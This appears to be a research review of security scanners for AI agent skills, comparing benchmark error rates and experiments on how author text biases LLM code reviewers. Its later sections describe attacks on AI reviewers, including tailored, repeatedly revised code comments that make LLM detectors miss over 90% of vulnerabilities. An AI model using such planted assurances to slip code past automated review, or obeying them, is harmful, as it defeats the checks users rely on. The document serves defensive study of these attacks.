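In the reports, one commercial scanner gave very different verdicts on code that appears to be the same, so a single verdict on a single copy is weak evidence. The 7 HIGH verdicts out of 24 are not a false positive rate, because they all concern a single design.

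### Disagreement across a whole hub

Scanners disagree about many skills besides this helper. Yang and colleagues crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub and collected audit results for most of them. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had assessed. It reported at least one finding rated High or above for 50.4%, compared with 28.0% for Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. For findings rated Low or above, the figures were 91.4% and 55.2%.

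Most of the skills SkillSpector advised against can't be malicious unless malicious skills are far more common on ClawHub than anyone has reported. Koc and colleagues recount that an early audit by Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, which is one of the highest published figures. If that share held across the hub and SkillSpector caught every malicious skill, about three quarters of its "do not install" verdicts would still fall on skills that aren't malicious. Some of those skills may be risky enough to avoid, so the verdicts aren't all mistakes, but a user who takes the advice to mean that a skill is malicious will usually be wrong.

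Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner called it suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, for known malware and bad reputations | 5,225 (7.75%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.57%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 32,856 (48.71%) |

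Of the skills scanned, 35,600 were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those scanned.

The 81.9% figure is not by itself a sign of unusual disagreement, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the other scanners. Suppose the scanners overlapped as much as their totals allow, so that VirusTotal flagged only skills that SkillSpector also flagged, and static analysis flagged only skills that VirusTotal also flagged. Then 84.1% of flagged skills would still have a flag from only one scanner, which is slightly more than the real figure.

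VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison, since they flag similar numbers of skills. Together they flagged 9,073, but they agreed on only 586. If their flags were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 343 by chance. Koc and colleagues adjust for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for VirusTotal and static analysis is very low, at 0.054. It is also low for SkillSpector with VirusTotal (0.045) and with static analysis (0.082), partly because the scanners in each pair flagged unequal numbers of skills. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their kappa would be only about 0.16.

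Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they inspect different things, not because any of them is deficient. Their main evidence is that, of the 206 skills ClawHub had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 and flagged all 14 of the others, so the 6.8% reflects missing results and is almost no evidence of whether SkillSpector can recognise a malicious skill. The general argument is still plausible, since the scanners do examine different things. But Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which run ClawScan and SkillSpector, and nobody can rule out deficiencies without knowing which skills are really malicious.

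### Why disagreement doesn't show which scanner is right

Suppose one scanner flags 5 of 100 skills, and another flags the same 5 plus 45 more. If only those 5 are malicious, the first scanner is perfect and the second raises 45 false alarms. If all 50 are malicious, the second is perfect and the first misses 45. The flags are the same in both cases, so counting them can't distinguish the two. That requires finding out by other means which skills are malicious.

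ClawScan's verdicts can't serve this purpose. A language model produces them from input that includes the three scanners' results, and Koc and colleagues warn readers not to treat them as ground truth. For example, SkillSpector's category "Dangerous Code Execution", which includes its finding on the helper's compiler command, appears in 5.2% of the skills ClawScan rated suspicious and 0.7% of those it rated clean. These rates would give a likelihood ratio of about 7 if suspicious meant malicious and clean meant honest, but "suspicious" on ClawHub means that a skill needs review, and the finding itself may have contributed to the verdict.

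Two scanners can also disagree and both be right if they check for different things. VirusTotal's engines can correctly report that a file matches no known malware, while SkillSpector correctly reports that the file can do more than a user would expect.

Some of the scanners' warnings about the LibreOffice helper don't match its code. In a HIGH report from 19 February, Gen Agent Trust Hub claimed that the shim bypasses standard security controls, but the shim can only make requests that the sandbox already allows. In March, ClawScan warned that the technique can affect processes across the whole system, but noted elsewhere, correctly, that the skill applies it only to LibreOffice.

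The HIGH reports on the copies from koolamusic, jackiexiao and l-yifan all leave out the helper's real security hole, which is that it loads an existing library file without checking it. In June, SkillSpector did warn that someone could tamper with the library in its shared temporary location, but it rated the finding only Medium.

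## Benchmark studies: how often scanners confuse honest and malicious skills

In a benchmark study, researchers label a set of skills as malicious or benign without relying on the scanners under test, then run the scanners on them and count the mistakes. A hub's verdicts lack these independent labels. The two most useful results are recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner blocks, and the false positive rate, the share of benign skills that it blocks. Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a "block" verdict.

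Many researchers rank scanners by F1 instead. This score combines the number of malicious skills blocked (TP), benign skills blocked (FP) and malicious skills missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect scanner has an F1 score of 1. But F1 doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed malicious skills, and the score also depends on the proportion of malicious skills in the test.

### Six scanners on seven datasets

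Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. (Their abstract gives a total of 1,147, but the counts in the paper add up to 1,477.) Two of the seven datasets are "wild", meaning other researchers had collected the malicious skills from public sources. In the other five, researchers had mostly written, generated or altered the malicious skills. Four of the scanners can use a language model, and the team ran each of those with three models.

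| Scanner | Model | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's in-house engine | None | 7.4% | 0% | No false positives to divide by |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 1.7 |
| skill-scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | 3.0 |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 5.3 |
| SkillSpector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | 3.0 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 4.2 |
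| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 10 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 15 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 3.1 |

Adding a language model to skill-scanner raised its recall from 36% to as much as 95%. It also raised the false positive rate, because the model can add to the rules' findings but can't remove any. SkillSpector lets its model discard findings too, and the scanner's false positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 but rose to 22.2% with GPT-5.4.

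The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. When Yang and colleagues switched skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, its recall rose by less than two percentage points, but it blocked almost five times as many benign skills. The likelihood ratio of a rejection fell from 15 to 3, so readers need to know which model skill-vetter used to judge how much its rejection means. The estimated cost per skill rose from about a tenth of a cent to 51 cents.

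### Why scanners block honest skills

To find out what had gone wrong, Yang and colleagues examined up to three findings for each benign skill that a scanner had blocked. They sorted 2,790 findings by cause:

| What the scanner flagged | Share of findings | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials, settings or local files | 36% | 47% were ordinary dealings with a service, 39% local data handling, 14% misread text |
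| Code that an attacker might exploit | 19% | 54% handled only local input, 45% were misreadings, 1% were possible vulnerabilities |
| Mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% | 43% were real mismatches, 18% only lacked a permission declaration, 39% were wrong or poorly supported |
| Text that reads like an order to the agent | 10% | 45% served the task, 40% were keyword coincidences, 15% were possible openings for an attacker |
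| Installing or running outside code | 9% | Ordinary setup steps whose downloads the scanner had not inspected |
| Incomplete inspection | 6% | Missing or unreadable code, which the scanner treated as a bad sign |
| Everything else | 7% | Mostly objections to a skill's content and worries about the packages it uses |

Security analysts distinguish a plain false alarm from a "benign true positive", an alert that correctly reports a behaviour which turns out to be harmless. Plain false alarms come from bad pattern matching, as when skillscan-security flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as code that runs other code. But 86% of the findings about credentials and local files were benign true positives, in which the skill did use a key or read a settings file. Better pattern matching won't remove those, because the scanner has to determine whether the skill needs the behaviour.

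An honest workaround will nearly always produce a benign true positive. The LibreOffice helper, for example, does compile a library and load it into another program, and a scanner should detect that.

In 43% of the mismatch findings, the description really was inaccurate or the permissions were too broad, but the skill was benign. Honest authors also write sloppy documentation, so a mismatch between a skill's description and its code is a reason to look more closely but little more.

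### Threats that scanners noticed and let through

Scanners that used only rules missed malicious skills mostly because they didn't detect the malicious part. When scanners that used a language model missed a malicious skill, they had usually detected the malicious part but let the skill through anyway. Yang and colleagues attribute between 64% and 90% of the misses, depending on the scanner, to findings that were rated too low or thrown out during review.

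AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses, and skill-vetter did so in 151 of 177. These totals count each model separately, so one skill can appear up to three times. The reasons were often poor. In 92 cases, skill-vetter discounted malicious instructions because the folder contained no code to carry them out, even though an agent reads instructions in order to follow them. In another 19, it approved the skill on condition that the user fix the problem first. AI-Infra-Guard dropped 120 findings as outside its scope and omitted 29 from its final report without explanation.

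AI-Infra-Guard dismissed only 20 of the 324 findings because it judged the behaviour legitimate, so accepting an innocent interpretation was a fairly small part of the problem in this benchmark. That may be because most of the malicious skills came from researchers who were covering a list of attack types and had less reason than a real attacker to make each one persuasive.

Skill-scanner and SkillSpector most often missed malicious skills because they rated the severity of their findings too low to trigger a block. Raising the ratings would catch more malicious skills but also block more benign ones, because benign skills often produce the same types of finding.

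### What better instructions achieved

Yang and colleagues then tried to correct both kinds of mistake in skill-vetter by adding two blocks of text to its checklist:

- The first tells the model not to drop an attack it has identified merely because the skill contains no code, the attack affects only the quality of the output, the harm comes later, or the user could remove the offending part.
- The second lists behaviour that isn't grounds for rejection by itself, such as logging in to a service the skill is meant to use, or installing packages that the task requires from well-known repositories. It asks for evidence of actual harm before the model rejects a skill.

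They tested the new version on skills they had not used before, running each of the three models three times on each of three datasets. The average F1 rose in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 0.227. False positives fell most with GPT-5.4 on skills from MalSkillBench, where the original version blocked about 66 of 150 benign skills and the new one blocked about 9. The new version also missed about 6 of 150 malicious skills, down from 11.

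These are large gains for a page of extra instructions. But the results were weaker on SkillSafetyBench, which played no part in the earlier analysis. With Qwen3.6, the model that gave the best overall score, the original skill-vetter missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the new version missed 114. With GPT-5.4, misses fell from 52 to 32, and with DeepSeek-V4 from 103 to 65. The 93% recall on one collection evidently doesn't carry over to attacks of a different kind.

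The experiment also doesn't show which block produced the result, because the team tested them only together. The second block has the same weakness as Gen's "primary purpose rule", because a skill's author can influence what the task seems to require. The team didn't test it on malicious skills written to exploit this.

### Two expert reviews of the same skills

All these error rates depend on the labels, and experts disagree about the labels too. Liu and colleagues called a skill malicious if it showed at least one of six behaviours and its implementation pointed to intentional abuse rather than an accidental bug. The six behaviours are credential theft, data exfiltration, running remote code, privilege abuse, manipulation of the agent, and hidden functions that a user couldn't infer from the description.

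The team used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills. It then ran the candidates in containers baited with fake credentials, and 762 did something that needed closer review. Two authors reviewed each of the 762 separately and counted a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable, which left 157 cases.

The two reviewers agreed in 94.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. The paper mentions nine disagreements, but 94.5% agreement on 762 skills would leave about 42, so it is unclear which cases the figure covers. The hubs' removal of all 157 skills is limited confirmation, because a hub has little to lose by deleting a skill that researchers have reported.

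Yang and colleagues applied their stricter test of intent, which classes doubtful cases as suspicious rather than malicious, and kept 95 of the 157. They also worked from the skills' instructions and accompanying files, whereas the first team had records of what each skill did when it ran. Some of the difference may come from this evidence rather than the criteria.

The same team re-reviewed a second wild collection, from MalSkillBench. Removing copies cut it from 703 skills to 193, and the reviewers confirmed 148 of those (77%) as malicious, compared with 61% for the 157.

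Reviewers within a team agree much more often than the two teams did, which makes sense because colleagues who develop a definition together tend to apply it the same way. A high kappa means that a team can apply its definition consistently, but another team can still classify the same skills differently. The comparison between teams is also incomplete. The second team checked only skills that the first had called malicious, so we don't know how many of the rejected candidates it would have called malicious.

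### How scanners handled the disputed skills

The re-review incidentally identified 34 skills that one team of experts had considered malicious and another considered benign. These are the closest thing in these benchmarks to a set of honest skills that look malicious.

Yang and colleagues report recall and F1 for each dataset, and the F1 formula then gives the number of benign skills blocked. The table compares the resulting likelihood ratios with those for all seven datasets combined.

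| Scanner and model | Malicious skills blocked (of 95) | Benign skills blocked (of 34) | Likelihood ratio here | Likelihood ratio overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, rules only | 91 | 4 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 83 | 8 | 3.7 | 15 |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 94 | 13 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Qwen3.6 | 69 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 87 | 14 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
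| skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 63 | 17 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| skill-scanner, GPT-5.4 | 37 | 15 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, DeepSeek-V4 | 9 | 9 | 0.4 | 11 |

In every row with a language model, the verdict is less informative for these skills than for the whole collection. The drop is large for AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4, which blocked a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones, so a block from that scanner was weak evidence that a skill in this dataset was benign.

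SkillSpector's rules did better here than elsewhere, possibly because more than half of the original 157 skills came from a single actor who reused a template. A rule that matched the template would catch many of them.

With only 34 skills, a few different verdicts would change the ratios. The first team may also have been right about some of these skills, in which case blocking them was correct. Even so, an error rate measured on ordinary benign skills probably understates the error rate for honest workarounds.

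### Language models against signatures

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection, with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The team generated 3,214 of the malicious skills by having a language model add an attack to an ordinary skill. An agent then ran each generated skill in a sandbox. The team kept the skill only if the system's activity log showed the intended behaviour, a second model confirmed it, or, for attacks made purely of instructions, the agent recognised the attack and refused. Of the remaining malicious skills, 703 came from the wild and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners.

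The team tested nine tools in 12 configurations. These six cover the range:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged (of 4,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 4.2 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 2.5 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 5.6 |
| skillscan-security | 84.0% | 2,542 (63.6%) | 1.3 |
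| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 14 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 216 |

Scanners that use a language model read a skill's instructions and scripts together, so they can recognise an attack that shows no known signs. But they also flag honest skills that install helper programs, run shell commands or ask for access tokens. Services such as VirusTotal and Snyk respond mainly to concrete signs, like a known malicious file. They rarely flag honest skills, but they miss most malicious ones.

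VirusTotal did much better on the wild skills, catching 87.9%. Most of these skills belong to a few campaigns that trick the user or agent into installing malware as a supposed prerequisite. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. The team started its search from public reports of malicious skills, so antivirus companies had probably had time to learn about many of them. VirusTotal might catch a smaller share of the skills in a new campaign.

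VirusTotal's four false positives should also be read with some caution, because the benign set may exclude skills that VirusTotal had flagged. The set consists of the most downloaded ClawHub skills that had passed the hub's own screening, which used VirusTotal.

Those skills are popular, so most are probably benign, but nobody reviewed all 4,000 by hand, and some of the 1,465 that Cisco's scanner flagged may have been flagged correctly. The share flagged also depends on the scanner's settings. Yang and colleagues drew 150 of their benign skills from the same 4,000, and their results imply that Cisco's scanner blocked 18 to 26 of them (12% to 17%), depending on the model. The 36.6% in MalSkillBench came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and possibly from a different version or threshold.

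This benchmark also shows why F1 can mislead. Guo and colleagues tested tools designed for other purposes, and one of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill. Its F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.36 for VirusTotal, even though a tool that flags everything has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Scanners that react to the wrong thing

A scanner can score well on a benchmark by learning features specific to its dataset. In *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They trained simple classifiers that count words or short strings of letters in a skill's main text. With a random split into training and test sets, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of the benign skills. When tested on sources excluded from training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones,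 apparently because it had learned to treat unfamiliar writing as malicious.

One source supplied most of those false positives and 455 of the 545 benign skills in the test, so 62.4% isn't a general estimate. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because honest workarounds are unfamiliar almost by definition, and this kind of classifier would tend to flag them for that alone.

Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the unseen sources. Cisco's scanner flagged 2.5% of the malicious skills and 1.1% of the benign ones. SkillSpector flagged none of the malicious skills and 0.6% of the benign ones, and SkillFortify flagged 25.3% of the malicious skills and 49.9% of the benign ones. These figures are weak evidence of how the scanners perform on a hub, because the scanners were given only each skill's main text, and SkillSpector ran without its language model.

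A scanner can also flag a malicious skill by luck. *MMSKILLRISK* (2026) reports a test of five scanners on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised versions of them. The scanners flagged between 3.6% and 14.3% of the clean skills and between 2.8% and 11.1% of the compromised ones. These percentages correspond to equal numbers of clean and compromised skills for each scanner: one, two, four, three and three of each.

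When the researchers compared the alerts by hand, the clean and compromised versions had largely the same ones. Most were about content already in the clean skill. The attack targeted a known weakness of such scanners, so the low detection rate doesn't apply to malicious skills in general. But a benchmark that counts only verdicts would record those alerts on compromised skills as successes, even though the scanner had flagged harmless content. Some of the recall in the other studies may also come from alerts on harmless content.

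### What an alarm means on a real hub

In a benchmark, about half the skills are malicious. On a hub, hardly any are. With 157 malicious skills in 98,380, a scanner with the recall and false positive rate that Cisco's had in MalSkillBench would produce:

- 0.927 × 157 ≈ 146 correct alarms
- (1,465 / 4,000) × 98,223 ≈ 35,974 false alarms

Only about 0.4% of the alarms from Cisco's scanner would be correct. The same calculation for VirusTotal gives about 34 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 26% would be correct. But VirusTotal would miss 123 of the 157 malicious skills, while Cisco's scanner would miss about 11.

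This calculation combines figures from different populations. The base rate comes from skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026, the false positive rates from popular skills on ClawHub, and the recall mostly from generated attacks. The results are sensitive to these choices:

| Assumption | Correct alarms, Cisco's scanner | Correct alarms, VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| 157 malicious skills, recall on the full benchmark | 0.4% | 26% |
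| Recall on wild skills only | 0.4% | 58% |
| 95 malicious skills, as in the re-review | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1,570 malicious skills | 3.9% | 78% |

The last row is there because 157 is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues checked a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would add about 80 to the total. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired during the one-minute test, and if many of those were malicious, the true number would be far higher.

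VirusTotal's figure is also uncertain because it rests on four false positives. If there had by chance been one, the result in the first row would have been 58%, and with ten it would have been 12%. The conclusion about Cisco's scanner is much firmer, because at least 96% of its alarms would be false under every assumption in the table.

### The skills that benchmarks leave out

More than 80% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench are synthetic, as are almost three quarters of those that Yang and colleagues used. Synthetic attacks cover types that are rare in the wild, but they may be easier to recognise in one respect. MalSkillBench's generator added a separately chosen attack to an existing benign skill, whereas a real attacker can choose a purpose for the skill that seems to require the suspicious code.

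The benign sets have the opposite gap, since they favour popular skills, skills that passed a screening, and skills with undisputed labels. Wang and colleagues removed 34 skills that one source called malicious and another benign (the re-review also gave 34, but from a different comparison). They also kept MalSkillBench's 4,000 benign skills out of their main benign set because the labels weren't strong enough. Yang and colleagues excluded every skill they had classified as risky or suspicious, because the scanners don't distinguish those categories from malicious ones.

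Each exclusion makes the labels more reliable but also removes some of the cases where honest and malicious skills are hardest to tell apart. The LibreOffice helper would have been excluded because it counts as risky. The causes of false positives also suggest that the test left out some of these hard cases. Fewer than 1% of the findings concerned hidden or obfuscated content, and most of the rest involved everyday operations such as reading a key or installing a package. None of the causes was specific to compiling code at runtime or preloading a library, although the findings about exploitable code could include some such cases.

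## Experiments on how an explanation changes an AI reviewer's verdict

The scanners with the highest recall in the benchmarks used a language model. The model reads the skill author's explanation along with the code, so the author can try to influence the verdict.

An explanation takes almost no effort to write, so it does little to separate honest authors from attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of honest workarounds and 80% of malicious imitations come with an explanation. The likelihood ratio of finding one is then 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so an explanation should make a reviewer very slightly more suspicious of the skill, not less.

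Checking what the explanation claims can change this. Suppose a check confirms 90% of the honest explanations and 20% of the malicious ones. The likelihood ratios are then:

- Explanation given and confirmed: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.3
- Explanation given and refuted: (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 11

If attackers learn to make only true claims, so that 90% of their claims also pass, the ratio for a confirmed explanation goes back to 1.3. But this limits them, because they need a real restriction that plausibly calls for the code they want to run.

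Researchers can measure how much such text affects a model's verdict by keeping the code fixed and changing the words around it. The experiments below did this with vulnerabilities (accidental security flaws in ordinary code), not malicious skills.

### The same code in a different context

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight language models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. Their main dataset, PrimeVul, pairs 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions with 435 benign counterparts. They also used 970 vulnerable Python snippets and 1,242 in Java. They varied three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

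- **Author:** a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer had written the code.
- **Task framing:** the prompt stressed either the benefit of clearing safe code or the damage from missing a vulnerability.
- **Earlier verdict:** an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

The team also used a second wording for each kind of context, in case the first was unusually persuasive. They then compared recall, the share of vulnerable functions that a model flagged, between the alarming and reassuring versions. The average difference, as a percentage of recall with a neutral prompt, was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for authorship.

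The table gives the differences in percentage points for the C and C++ functions, using the wordings described above. A positive number means the model found more vulnerabilities with the alarming version.

| Model | Author | Task framing | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
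| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Framing affected every model in the same direction. Most of the effect came from the reassuring prompt, which cut recall by 25 points on average compared with the neutral one. The warning about missed vulnerabilities hardly changed recall. A scanner's operator normally writes the prompt and can reduce this effect by choosing neutral wording.

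Authorship affected the five open models much more than the three commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts barely changed on average, but Shahriar and colleagues found that it cleared 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was an expert and 15 others only when the author was a junior developer. They interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out. It could also be noise, since a model can change its answer between identical runs and only 27 of the 435 functions changed.

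Context had less influence on verdicts about vulnerabilities that a model can recognise from a familiar pattern. When the context concerned authorship, the average difference was 8.6 points for these vulnerabilities and 17.0 points for those that require following the program's behaviour step by step.

### Flagging more code or judging it better

A reviewer can find more vulnerabilities by getting better at recognising them or simply by flagging more code, which also raises the false positive rate. In this experiment, recall and the false positive rate rose and fell together by nearly equal amounts, with a regression slope of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.97. Of 48 combinations of model, context and wording, only 14 raised recall more than the false positive rate, and none of those involved a commercial model. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how willing a model is to flag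 code but hardly changes its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

But the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from benign ones. Precision, the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. With equal numbers of vulnerable and benign functions, the likelihood ratio of a flag is precision / (1 − precision), so it lay between about 0.96 and 1.2. The two functions in a PrimeVul pair are often nearly identical, and a model that can't tell them apart will react to context the same way for both. On easier material, a reassuring context might also make models worse at distinguishing vulnerable functions from benign ones, and this experiment couldn't have detected that.

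The models' answers support the conclusion more directly. GPT-5.2 missed nine vulnerabilities under both the neutral prompt and the one that described the author as a junior developer, but flagged them when the prompt described the author as a security expert. It correctly identified the flaw in two of the nine and part of it in two more. In the other five, it gave a plausible but wrong reason.

If a reasonably good scanner has already called a function vulnerable, the function is more likely to be vulnerable, so a sensible reviewer should be more willing to flag it, even if that means flagging some benign functions too. Shahriar and colleagues treat the extra false positives as a sign of bias, which seems too strong when the earlier verdicts come from a trustworthy source. The criticism is fair when the source is the person whose code is under review, because an attacker can write anything.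 In the study's simulation of a code-review tool, text under the contributor's control caused Llama 3.3 to miss 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously found, and the three commercial models to miss between 16% and 45% of theirs.

### False assurances and false alarms

An author's explanation is nearly always an assurance that the code is safe, since authors don't label their own code malicious. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used notes from a static-analysis program to test whether models scrutinise assurances as carefully as alarms.

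They wrote an analyser that lists the sensitive operations in a C or C++ function, such as reading from an array, and notes which safety checks protect each one. They then showed models vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul under six conditions:

1. No notes.
2. All the true notes.
3. Only the true notes about operations that the patch affected.
4. Only true notes about other operations.
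5. A false assurance, which claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check.
6. A false alarm, which claimed that a patched function lacked the check it had gained.

The false notes cited specific lines, so a model could refute them by reading the function. The whole study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

Showing all the true notes barely helped, changing accuracy by about two percentage points for each of the two configurations tested. False assurances did more harm. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes about the relevant operations and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms made the model better at clearing patched functions, although their content would suggest the opposite. It correctly cleared 67% with true notes and 79% with false alarms,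 apparently because an alarm led it to look for the check, which it then found.

To compare the two directions, Liu and Gao calculated how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The researchers calculated the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on patched ones. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift, so it would be zero for a model that followed both kinds of note equally. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, then wrote down their hypothesis and tested it on seven new models. The average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, which gives an asymmetry of +0.16 when calculated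 from the unrounded shifts (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points.

Some of the drop may come from losing correct warnings, since each false assurance on a vulnerable function replaced one. True notes about the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's recall by about six points over no notes, so losing the warnings could account for part of its 11-point fall.

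The models' written answers suggest that they checked the two kinds of claim differently. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could check most false assurances but hadn't. Qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

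A comment explaining an honest workaround, such as the one in the LibreOffice helper, gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. Such a comment is harder to check than Liu and Gao's false notes because its truth depends on the user's sandbox, which a reviewer can't see by reading the file. However, a model may trust an analysis tool's output more than a comment from an unknown author.

### Two conflicting studies of code comments

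Two studies tested whether comments inside the code change an AI reviewer's verdict, and their results seem to contradict each other. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found no significant effect. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, used comments to make detectors miss more than 90% of the vulnerabilities those detectors had previously found.

| | Thornton | Wu and Nita-Rotaru |
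|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Eight general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | Four specialised detectors, built on Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
| Code | 100 short synthetic samples in Python, JavaScript and Java | 125 C and C++ functions that a model wrote for tasks based on real security fixes |
| Flaws | 91 types | One type, a missing check for an empty pointer |
| Comments | Written in advance and never changed | Tailored to each function and revised using the detector's answers |
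| Attempts per function | One for each kind of comment | Up to 60 |
| Result | Detection fell by at most 4 points and rose by up to 5 | The detectors missed 91% to 100% of flaws they had found before |

The studies used different comments, which explains most of their disagreement. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried a single fixed comment, and the detectors then missed only 39 of the 438 flaws they had previously found (9%). Individual detectors missed between 2.6% and 17.3%. This result is close to Thornton's.

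Tailoring the comments helped. A single first version of a tailored comment succeeded in 15% to 37% of cases, depending on its style, but at least one of the ten first versions worked for 43% to 100% of functions, depending on the detector. Further revisions brought these figures above 90%.

Repeated attempts would sometimes succeed even without persuasion. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 61% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts on the same function aren't independent. The detectors were also somewhat inconsistent. VulTrial, for example, correctly flagged 105 of the 125 uncommented functions in one part of the study and 98 in another. Liu and Gao dropped a similar measure from their own work because harmless changes to the prompt changed verdicts at similar rates.

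An attacker who can run a scanner themselves can try as many versions as they like and publish the one that passes. Thornton's experiment is closer to the case of an author who writes one comment without testing it first, and Thornton states that it didn't model attackers who revise their comments.

Thornton's null result also has limits. The significance test compares the number of samples a model detected only without the comment to the number it detected only with the comment. If a comment had caused five new misses and no new detections, the result would have been p = 0.063, so the test couldn't have confirmed a five-point drop in 100 samples. Thornton scored responses by keyword, so a model could get credit for mentioning a flaw while dismissing it. The samples were also fairly easy, since Thornton had confirmed that ordinary static-analysis tools could detect every flaw. Shahriar and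 colleagues found that context has less influence on flaws with a recognisable pattern.

The studies also used different models, but that probably isn't the main explanation. Thornton's three open models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws in uncommented code, and the fixed comments had no significant effect on them either. Neither study shows what happens when an attacker revises comments against a frontier model. Liu and Gao describe another team's work, in which repeatedly refined text around a code change hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems. Newer systems are therefore probably not immune. *Adversarial deception*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports tests in which the effect of comments claiming safety varied by model. One non-frontier model detected less with every variant.

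### Telling a model to distrust comments

The obvious defence is to tell the model that comments are untrustworthy. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested this and three alternatives:

- The first instruction told the detector to base its verdict only on the code.
- A stronger instruction asked it to reach a verdict from the code first, and to revise that verdict only if it found a real mistake in its reasoning.
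- In the third defence, the detector analysed a copy without comments in a separate call and received that analysis before seeing the comments.
- In the fourth, another model removed every comment whose claims it couldn't verify from the visible code.

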